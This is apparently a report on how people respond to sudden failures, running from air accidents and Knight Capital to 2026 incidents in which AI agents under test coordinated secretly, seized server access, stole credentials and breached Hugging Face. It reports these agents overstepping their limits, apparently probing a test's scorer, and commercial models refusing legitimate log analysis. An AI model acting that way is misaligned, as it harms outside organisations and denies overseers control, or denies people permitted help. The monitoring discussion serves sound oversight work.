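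Incident responders would be much harder to study over time, because a simulated incident is new to a responder only once and each round of testing would need a different one. If a responder took longer to diagnose the second incident than the first, her ability might have declined, or the second incident might have been harder. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving half the responders the incidents in the opposite order, but they would need far more responders than most companies employ.

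## What accident investigations show about unpractised responses

Accident investigators use recorders, logs and interviews to reconstruct real emergencies, in which people had no warning and a great deal to lose. A single case can show where the response went wrong and how the situation differed from anything the people had practised, but not how often people fail.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 carrying 228 people left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. At about 2:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The times below come from the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

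| Time (UTC) | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the stall warning sounded twice, briefly. | The less experienced co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | Displayed speeds were wrong. | The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds", read out fault messages and then asked his colleague to descend. |
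| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. | The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | The speed readings became invalid, which silenced the stall warning. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain came back. |
| About 2:12:17 | The readings became valid and the warning restarted. | The pilot flying had pushed the nose down. |
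| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea. | |

The original fault made the speed readings wrong for only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. The aircraft would have stayed close to level flight with almost no nose-up or nose-down input from the pilots, but they climbed until the wings stalled.

The stall warning also misled them. The computers ignored the angle of the wings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. It came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

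Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, so the BEA had to infer what they believed. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust. He probably felt the aircraft shaking, which his training had linked with excessive speed as well as with a stall. The flight director had reappeared and was displaying commands for a nose-up attitude. He may also have relied on the computers to prevent a stall, without realising that they had stopped doing so when they rejected the airspeed data.

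According to the crew's training records, the pilot flying had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months before the accident and his colleague six months before, but the exercise was set at take-off. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their simulator practice with stall warnings, in 2004 and 1998, was at low altitude, and they knew the warning was coming.

Skill decay could therefore explain why the pilots did not recognise the stall, and lack of initial training could explain their rough handling. They had practised the airspeed procedure fairly recently, yet neither called for it. Pilots in the simulator studies similarly knew a recovery but did not use it when surprised. Repeating the same take-off exercise more often would have addressed very little of these problems.

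The BEA also criticised the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety case. Engineers had treated loss of airspeed readings as manageable because they expected any crew to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. But failing at one step can make the next harder. On this flight, the early loss of control made the diagnosis harder, and the crew never reached the procedure. The safety case also relied on pilots still recognising a stall after years with almost no exposure to one, which amounts to assuming no skill decay.

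The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the BEA called for training in how to manage a crew during a surprise. European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in their training, although NLR found that knowledge of how to do this effectively was limited.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on a similar assumption about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated when either of two sensors indicated a steep angle. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

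The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unintended tail movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure for stopping it, which includes switching off the electric trim. It therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and so had to meet less demanding safety requirements.

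Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail directly rather than simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavy and saw the nose drop. Three crews who later had a faulty sensor in flight faced all of this, plus a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

| Flight | What happened | What the crew did | Outcome |
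|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | The column shook throughout, speeds and altitudes disagreed, and the nose-down commands kept returning. | They countered several commands before noticing the pattern. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. | The crew landed safely. |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | The same fault produced more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes. | They countered each command with the trim switches, but the last few only partly. | All 189 people died. |
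| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | A larger sensor error produced similar alerts. | They apparently switched off the electric trim but still had to pull hard to hold the nose up. The trim was apparently on again shortly before the crash. | All 157 people died. |

None of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the trim switched off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months later, so a correct written instruction was not enough to save an aircraft that was already badly out of trim.

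The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert a fault could trigger when they assume pilots will respond promptly, and to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. It also asked for alerting systems that show pilots what to do first. The NTSB cited a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which had already found that manufacturers had no method for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design.

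The NTSB can't make rules, so change depended on the FAA and Congress. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots. The next month, Congress passed a law barring the FAA from approving new airliner designs after 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise. Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. These changes reduce what pilots have to do or give them better information, but they don't establish how quickly a pilot will respond.

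The payments company would repeat Boeing's mistake if it tested its operator with one clear alert that the agent needed stopping. A real fault might delay payments, set off the fraud monitor and prompt customers to call before anyone mentioned the agent. Her response time in the drill would then be a poor estimate of her response time in a real fault.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician installing new code in 2012 missed one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but Knight had earlier moved the function that made it stop and had never retested the code.

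On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's system produced dozens of error messages before the problem reached the market, and staff ignored them. The server then kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the originals. Knight lost more than $460 million, as *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports.

Knight Capital made the problem worse when it tried to fix it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a technology team searching for the fault while trading continued, with no incident procedures. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the faulty old code running on all eight, and the unwanted orders multiplied. The episode lasted about 45 minutes.

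The staff presumably suspected the new code because the trouble began on its first day. Removing the latest change is a standard first step when software fails, so they probably went wrong by applying a familiar response to the wrong diagnosis, not because they lacked skill. The payments company could make the same error by undoing the agent's most recent changes, one of which might be the repair that was containing the damage.

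Disconnecting Knight Capital's system from the market would have stopped the losses whether the new code, the old code or the server was to blame. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes controls that halt a malfunctioning system in its lessons for other brokers. Stopping also has drawbacks, but an organisation can decide in advance when it would accept them, which is much easier than diagnosing unfamiliar code while losing money.

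### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs people who respond to requests from its cars in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to proceed.

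Three days later, Waymo wrote in a post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that the confirmation requests had arrived in a "concentrated spike". It said the backlog had delayed answers and added to congestion. Cars waited in the road, and some blocked other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School that quotes the post, points out that staff may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they treat each request separately.

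An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests normally arrive each minute, they keep up. If 60 a minute arrive for half an hour, 600 requests pile up and the last car in the queue waits 15 minutes. After demand returns to normal, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. A team with plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day can therefore fail badly when many cars meet the same problem at once.

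The delays affected emergency services. At least three cars got in the way, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and acknowledged that the surge had also slowed its answers to first responders who called its hotline.

Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Staff confirmed every day that junctions were clear, so more practice at this would probably have saved little time. The unusual decision was when to stop answering requests one by one and withdraw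 the fleet.

Waymo told Reuters that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and that it was adapting the process to a larger fleet (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025). A software update now gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the queue but also removes some human checks, so safety depends more on the cars' own decisions. The company also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. Koopman and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want operators to face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

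Companies that run many copies of an AI agent face the same risk. If each agent needs help about once an hour, one operator may be able to supervise 50 of them, but only if they need help at different times. A faulty update or an outage at a shared supplier could leave all 50 needing help within a minute.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, less than eight months before the Air France crash, another A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to the false readings by pitching the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

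According to the ATSB's account of its preliminary findings, the crew recovered within seconds and climbed back to 37,000 feet before they started on the many failure messages. The aircraft then pitched down again and lost about 400 feet, and they recovered just as quickly. They sent air traffic control an urgency call and raised it to a MAYDAY when the cabin crew told them how serious the injuries were. They then diverted to Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia, and landed.

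The pilots could not have practised this failure. The maker of the air data unit had not identified it in its own failure analysis, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. The investigation lasted more than three years, but the crew did not need to know why the nose had dropped before responding. The immediate response was to bring it back up, whatever the cause. Pilots correct an aircraft's attitude in ordinary flying, so the crew were well practised at this.

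Several other things probably helped. The sudden drop made the problem obvious, whereas the Air France pilots could not easily feel that they were approaching a stall. Two of the three air data units still worked normally. The crew had plenty of height and dealt with the flight path before turning to the messages. They also changed their plan when the cabin crew gave them new information.

The pilots were also fortunate. The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, so unlike the 737 MAX crews, they did not have to counteract the flight computers for long. Their recovery came too late to prevent the injuries, most of them to people who were not wearing seat belts. Redesigned flight computer software has since removed the weakness, which pilot training could not have done.

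The payments company's equivalent would be a response that works before anyone understands the fault. Stopping the agent's sessions and cancelling its scheduled jobs limits further damage wherever the note came from. The operator can practise these steps even though she can't rehearse the diagnosis. She also needs to know what else depends on the agent, because the Waymo outage suggests that stopping it may itself do harm.

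### Hindsight and missing cases

Anyone who reads about Air France 447 knows that the aircraft is about to stall, so they can pick out the signals that turned out to matter, and the right action looks obvious. The pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning, and a different alarm sounded for 34 of those seconds. The BEA says that, "with hindsight", one co-pilot did not need to switch to another source of data, but it also explains that he had reason to doubt his instruments.

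One way to limit hindsight bias is to ask whether an action would have made sense if another likely cause had been the real one. Removing Knight's new code would have been right if that code had been faulty. Reducing thrust and raising the nose would have suited an aircraft that was flying too fast. This test helps separate poor decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly, though it doesn't excuse everything the Air France crew did, since they had a stall warning for 54 seconds.

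The NTSB's report on the 737 MAX is less exposed to this problem because it compared the accident pilots' responses with assumptions Boeing had made before either crash. Its standard therefore did not depend on knowing how the flights ended. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The payments company could also set its standard before any incident, by writing down how soon it expects someone to notice a fault and halt the agent.

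A harder problem is that investigators study failures far more often than good recoveries. Qantas 72 might have attracted much less attention if nobody had been hurt. Suppose 1,000 crews meet the same fault, and 600 of them do not use the correct procedure. Three of those 600 crash, as does one of the 400 who do use it. Omitting the procedure doubles the risk of a crash, from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, but 597 of the 600 crews who omit it still land safely. The accident files cover only the four crashes. Three of those involve the omission, which makes it look deadly, and nobody could calculate the actual risk from these four cases alone.

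Before the Air France accident, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and many had doubted the stall warning or not used the procedure. Air France analysed the incidents and interviewed most of the pilots who reported them. In autumn 2008 it concluded that safety was not immediately affected, since the crews had kept control. It decided to replace the probes, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash. But according to the BEA, neither the airline nor anyone else involved had recognised that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure.

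Lion Air also had a successful recovery to learn from on the flight before the first crash. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light. The NTSB's summary of his report does not mention the repeated nose-down commands or the switches that had stopped them. Another crew then took off in the same aircraft and met the same fault. At the payments company, an operator who halts the agent in time would need to report what she saw and did as fully as if she had failed, or the next operator may have to work out the response again.

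## How people responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Like Lion Air, OpenAI had an early warning that could have helped the next people who faced the same problem. On Saturday 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff that AI agents were scanning the company's research network. The staff worked out which test the agents were taking and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

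Hugging Face published a short disclosure of the breach on 16 July 2026 and a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI described its own response in a technical report in August. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not review OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so the only detailed account of how OpenAI's staff responded is the company's own.

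| Date (UTC) | What automated monitoring did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Unknown | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reach the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A tool at OpenAI flagged network scanning. | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised against the need to stop. |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server at OpenAI. | Responders found that agents had taken the server over, and rebuilt it. |
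| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's software linked several security signals. | Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access. |
| 16 to 17 July | None reported | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity at 12:03. | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | None reported | The two companies compared evidence and realised that they were investigating the same incident. |

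### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately. In May, some began leaving each other messages on a server that supplied them with software packages. A team noticed this around 26 May and could have raised it with the people who handle incidents, but OpenAI does not say in its report whom the team told.

The responders on 27 June traced the scanning to ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also saw that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Scanning a network can look like normal behavior during a hacking test, so the staff may have noticed the right signs but misinterpreted them, as the surprised pilots did in the simulator.

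OpenAI's responders also missed that agents had given themselves administrator access to the server the evening before. They found this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the server out. They then quickly revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. The next day they told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

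The repair fixed the server, which would have suited an ordinary break-in, but it did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate through whatever they could find. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. But one team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. The payments company would make the same mistake if its reviewer deleted the agent's note and told nobody that the agent was writing notes.

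OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If the agents had been harmless, stopping them would only have delayed a test, and OpenAI accepted such a delay a week later when the server failed. The decision to continue on 27 June therefore looks weak even given what the staff knew at the time, although they may have had reasons that OpenAI did not publish.

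### What Hugging Face noticed and what it lacked

The agents first obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's live servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the detailed timeline by the IT company noze. So they were active inside Hugging Face for almost 58 hours. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part.

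Software detected the attack before people did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts linked several of them and flagged the compromise. Later summaries are more critical. noze reports that several security tools produced signals, but that the alerts were rated less serious than they should have been and were not connected during the attack. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that the software did detect the attack but did not get anyone's attention, and that staff had not reacted to several days of blocked attempts.

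Hugging Face needed better rules for rating alerts if its software underrated the attack, or someone on duty if the software rated it correctly and nobody looked. The company says it has since improved both its detection and its alerting, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The reference to any day of the week suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

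OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't report how many people were on duty, and with only three dates, the timing could be a coincidence. But agents work through the weekend at full speed, so a company that runs them can't rely on staff who work only on weekdays.

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not whose system it was. It considered two explanations, both wrong: someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules, or someone was running a freely available model without any. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, later told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things"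 and had been exploring what it could do.

The wrong explanation did little harm to the immediate response. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, all of which would have been right whoever was attacking. The crew of Qantas 72 likewise didn't need to know why the aircraft had pitched down before they levelled it.

Working out what the agents had done was harder. The agents had left more than 17,000 events in the logs, too many to read by hand, so the responders asked commercial AI models to analyse them. The models refused because their safety rules could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they estimated would usually take days. According to noze, a simple search of the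 logs had recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent.

Hugging Face mainly advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. A rehearsal with realistic attack data might have exposed this obstacle in advance, but more practice at reading logs would not have removed it.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

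After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July. Less than two weeks after finding that their own agents had taken over a server, OpenAI's staff had read that autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they apparently did not connect the two.

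An attack on OpenAI itself finally prompted a search. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the research network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a storage service and gained full control of one of the machines. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. OpenAI's published times do not show how much of the delay was spent noticing the alert, investigating it or deciding to act.

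While clearing up on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server. The two teams learned from this exchange, rather than from any alert, that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. The attack had ended a week earlier.

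Stopping everything took OpenAI even longer. It blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It then found another version of a model from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The payments company could overlook its scheduled jobs in the same way.

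### What the investigators still disagree about

OpenAI concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An agent's aim matters during an incident as well as afterwards, because people who disagree about it may also disagree about where the agent will go next.

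It is also unclear how much of the attack people stopped. The recovered record contains 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Some of the decline may have happened without anyone intervening. If so, people responded more slowly than the time to containment suggests.

Wijk and colleagues' experience shows that specialists can misread an unfamiliar failure even with weeks available and no time pressure. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Until their third visit, they mistook an agent's name in the messages for a phase of a project. One of them later published an essay called *The Hugging Face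 attack surprised me*.

The companies have also revised their descriptions of the incidents. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on outside services. He does not regard such revisions as a failure, as long as companies date them so that readers can see who knew what and when. Further revisions could change the figures in this section.

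### Medicare, Anthropic and the September training run

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 6 October, OpenAI called its own response "not good enough".

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to detect the access, depending on which day in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because by the second, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and had to decide whom to tell.

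OpenAI had given notice much faster in July, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. But it needed Hugging Face's help to cancel them, so the notification was part of the repair. A company can often finish repairs without telling a government, so someone has to treat that notification as a separate task. In its August report, OpenAI had promised to settle who decides such matters. It published the report 15 days before notifying the Australian government, so either the new arrangement was not yet working or it did not produce a quick decision.

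Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The earliest breach happened between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure. Judging Anthropic's response requires knowing when its staff discovered that breach. Discovery in April would mean they were slow to disclose it, while discovery in late July would mean their monitoring was slow but their disclosure was prompt.

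The shortest delay followed an event on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. In June, OpenAI's staff had let agents continue after a comparable sign that they were exceeding their limits. OpenAI may have lowered its threshold for stopping by September. But the company was also under intense public scrutiny by then, and the Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents from the summer.

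The table gives each delay from the start of the event. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Event | To detection | To containment | To notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board at OpenAI, 12 May | About 2 weeks | 54 days for the first server, 69 days for its replacement | Unknown |
| Agents take over OpenAI's server, 26 June | About 1 day for related scanning, 9 days for the takeover | 9 days | 10 days (JFrog) |
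| Hugging Face breach, 11 July: response by Hugging Face | Unknown, but less than 2.4 days | 2.4 days | 5 days (public) |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July: response by OpenAI | 9 days | 8.5 days until it began stopping the test | 9 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (public) |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | 84 days (Australian government) |
| Earliest Anthropic breach, April | Unknown | Unknown | 91 to 120 days (public) |
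| Event in OpenAI training run, 20 September | Unknown | Unknown for the run, at most 5 days for the wider pause | At most 5 days (public) |

Containment comes before detection in the fourth row because OpenAI began stopping its test in response to the attack on its own network, before it realized that the test involved Hugging Face.

In the Medicare case and in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach, detecting the problem took longer than escalating it. With the message board, the main problem was escalation. Someone at OpenAI saw the board after about two weeks, but agents kept using it or its replacement for nearly eight more weeks. An extra monitoring tool would have done little to shorten those eight weeks unless its alerts had reached someone with the authority and a reason to act.

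### Was lost skill to blame?

None of the published accounts includes a test for skill decay. Such a test would require a skill the responders once had and a record of how well they performed when they last practised it. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face had presumably investigated intrusions before, but they had never dealt with hundreds of agents cooperating without permission. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

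The accounts support other explanations much more strongly. Hugging Face's alerts did not bring people in soon enough, and its responders lacked a usable AI model. At OpenAI, knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. OpenAI also says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding required several specialist teams. It has since promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify an affected party, which suggests this had been unclear.

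This evidence does not rule out weaker skills. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June could have been out of practice, poorly trained or too trusting of a familiar explanation. OpenAI has not published enough about the staff's training and reasoning to distinguish between these possibilities.

More thorough investigations might not settle it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent researchers to answer. Nearly all are about the agents, such as which models were involved, how their reasoning developed and whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour. To learn about skill decay, an investigator would also have to interview the people on call and see their training records, as air accident investigators do. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*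 argued that OpenAI should have offered the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The cases are also a poor sample. There are only a few, most come from one company, and all of them became known because somebody found them. The table leaves out agents that nobody caught, so the typical delay could be much longer. Quick, successful responses are probably missing too, as they are from accident files. The companies also chose what to publish. OpenAI's admissions about May and June are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but its claims about how well its new measures would have worked need more caution.

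### What the companies changed

OpenAI's largest change is to monitor much more of its models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour who can end the experiment. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers, and another to halt every run of a given type at once.

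OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it may still miss a different kind of failure.

An earlier alert would not have been enough, because staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule about pausing addresses that decision more directly, because staff must now justify continuing a test, which in June they apparently did by default. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that list, knowing that the scanning came from a hacking test should no longer be enough reason to leave the agents running.

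If both 30-minute limits are met, a pause will come within an hour of a finding. On 19 July, the agents began reading the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, so a pause within an hour of that alert would have prevented them from reading the secrets.

The limits will be harder to keep if most alerts are false. Suppose the monitors send 50 severe alerts a week and one is real. Staff who pause work for every alert they can't explain will annoy their colleagues, and they can avoid this by quickly deciding that an alert is harmless. They would usually be right, but they might dismiss the real alert too. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

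Hugging Face has tightened its paging and the controls on its computer systems, and OpenAI plans automated tests of its security controls. Neither company lists practice for responders among its changes. Automated tests of the controls do not show whether someone paged at night will stop the agents. Kaspersky recommends drills that measure how quickly key staff respond to a critical incident, including at night and on weekends.

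## What error probability to assume: error records and human reliability methods

Some of the staff OpenAI pages about a severe alert will miss its new 30-minute limit. To judge how much protection the limit gives, the company would need a human error probability, which is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Nobody seems to have published these counts for people who supervise AI agents, so planners have to borrow figures from other industries, mainly nuclear power, and adjust them.

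### What error records count

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) presents a draft database of error rates that NRC staff gathered from plant records, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert estimates. One source, Preischl and Hellmich's analysis of maintenance events at German nuclear plants, divides the number of errors in each kind of task by the number of times staff did the task. Staff made 3 errors in 3,067 attempts at sequences of tasks they performed often, 1 in 48 at rare ones and 1 in 3 at extremely rare ones. The draft gives a summary range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3 for errors in carrying out actions, although the lowest German rate in its table on familiarity is 1 in 1,470.

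People probably make more errors on rare tasks, but the highest rate in this range is based on a single mistake. With one error in three attempts, the true rate could be from about 1 to 91 percent. Preischl and Hellmich also started from events in which somebody had made an error, so a task that staff did three times without a mistake would probably not appear. If staff did ten rare tasks three times each, with a true error rate of 5 percent, on average one or two of the tasks would go wrong and enter the records at 1 in 3 or worse, and the others would not appear. The rates for common tasks may be too low, because staff correct many slips before the slips cause a reported event.

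Simulator records avoid this problem because instructors grade successes as well as failures. In SACADA, an NRC database of operator training, operators' diagnoses were unsatisfactory in 13 of 1,718 standard scenarios, 7 of 800 "novel" ones and 8 of 69 "anomaly" ones. The label "novel" made almost no difference, and Xing and colleagues class even the anomalies as scenarios that operators have trained for but seldom perform. Missing information mattered more, with unsatisfactory diagnoses in 8 of the 31 cases where information was missing and 20 of the 2,582 where it was not.

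Licensed operators also take regular requalification examinations in a simulator. In *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, Gore, Dukelow and colleagues found 45 failures among 4,071 critical tasks in these examinations. Each task belonged to one operator, so the figure does not show how often a whole crew would fail.

Whole crews did far worse in a scenario that researchers designed to be difficult. Ten crews lost the water supply to their steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Their procedure was to start emergency cooling when the level in two generators fell below 12 percent, but two gauges had stuck at 16 and 14 percent. A crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started the cooling. A weak pump also kept the crews busy trying to restore the normal supply. Seven of the ten crews failed to start the cooling when they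 should have.

| Record | What the denominator counts | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German maintenance, frequent | Times staff did the sequence of tasks | 3 of 3,067 | 0.1% |
| German maintenance, extremely rare | Times staff did the sequence of tasks | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Simulator training, standard scenario | Graded diagnoses | 13 of 1,718 | 0.8% |
| Simulator training, anomaly | Graded diagnoses | 8 of 69 | 12% |
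| Requalification examinations | Critical tasks of individual operators | 45 of 4,071 | 1.1% |
| Feedwater scenario with stuck gauges | Whole crews | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The examination and the feedwater scenario both tested licensed operators in simulators, yet the failure rates differ by a factor of more than 60. General competence can hardly explain the difference. An examination mostly tests what people have prepared for, whereas the feedwater crews had to realise that their instruments and procedure were misleading. A reviewer who sees every automated test pass while the agent disables a security check is in much the same position as those crews, so an error probability of 1 percent would be a very optimistic assumption for her.

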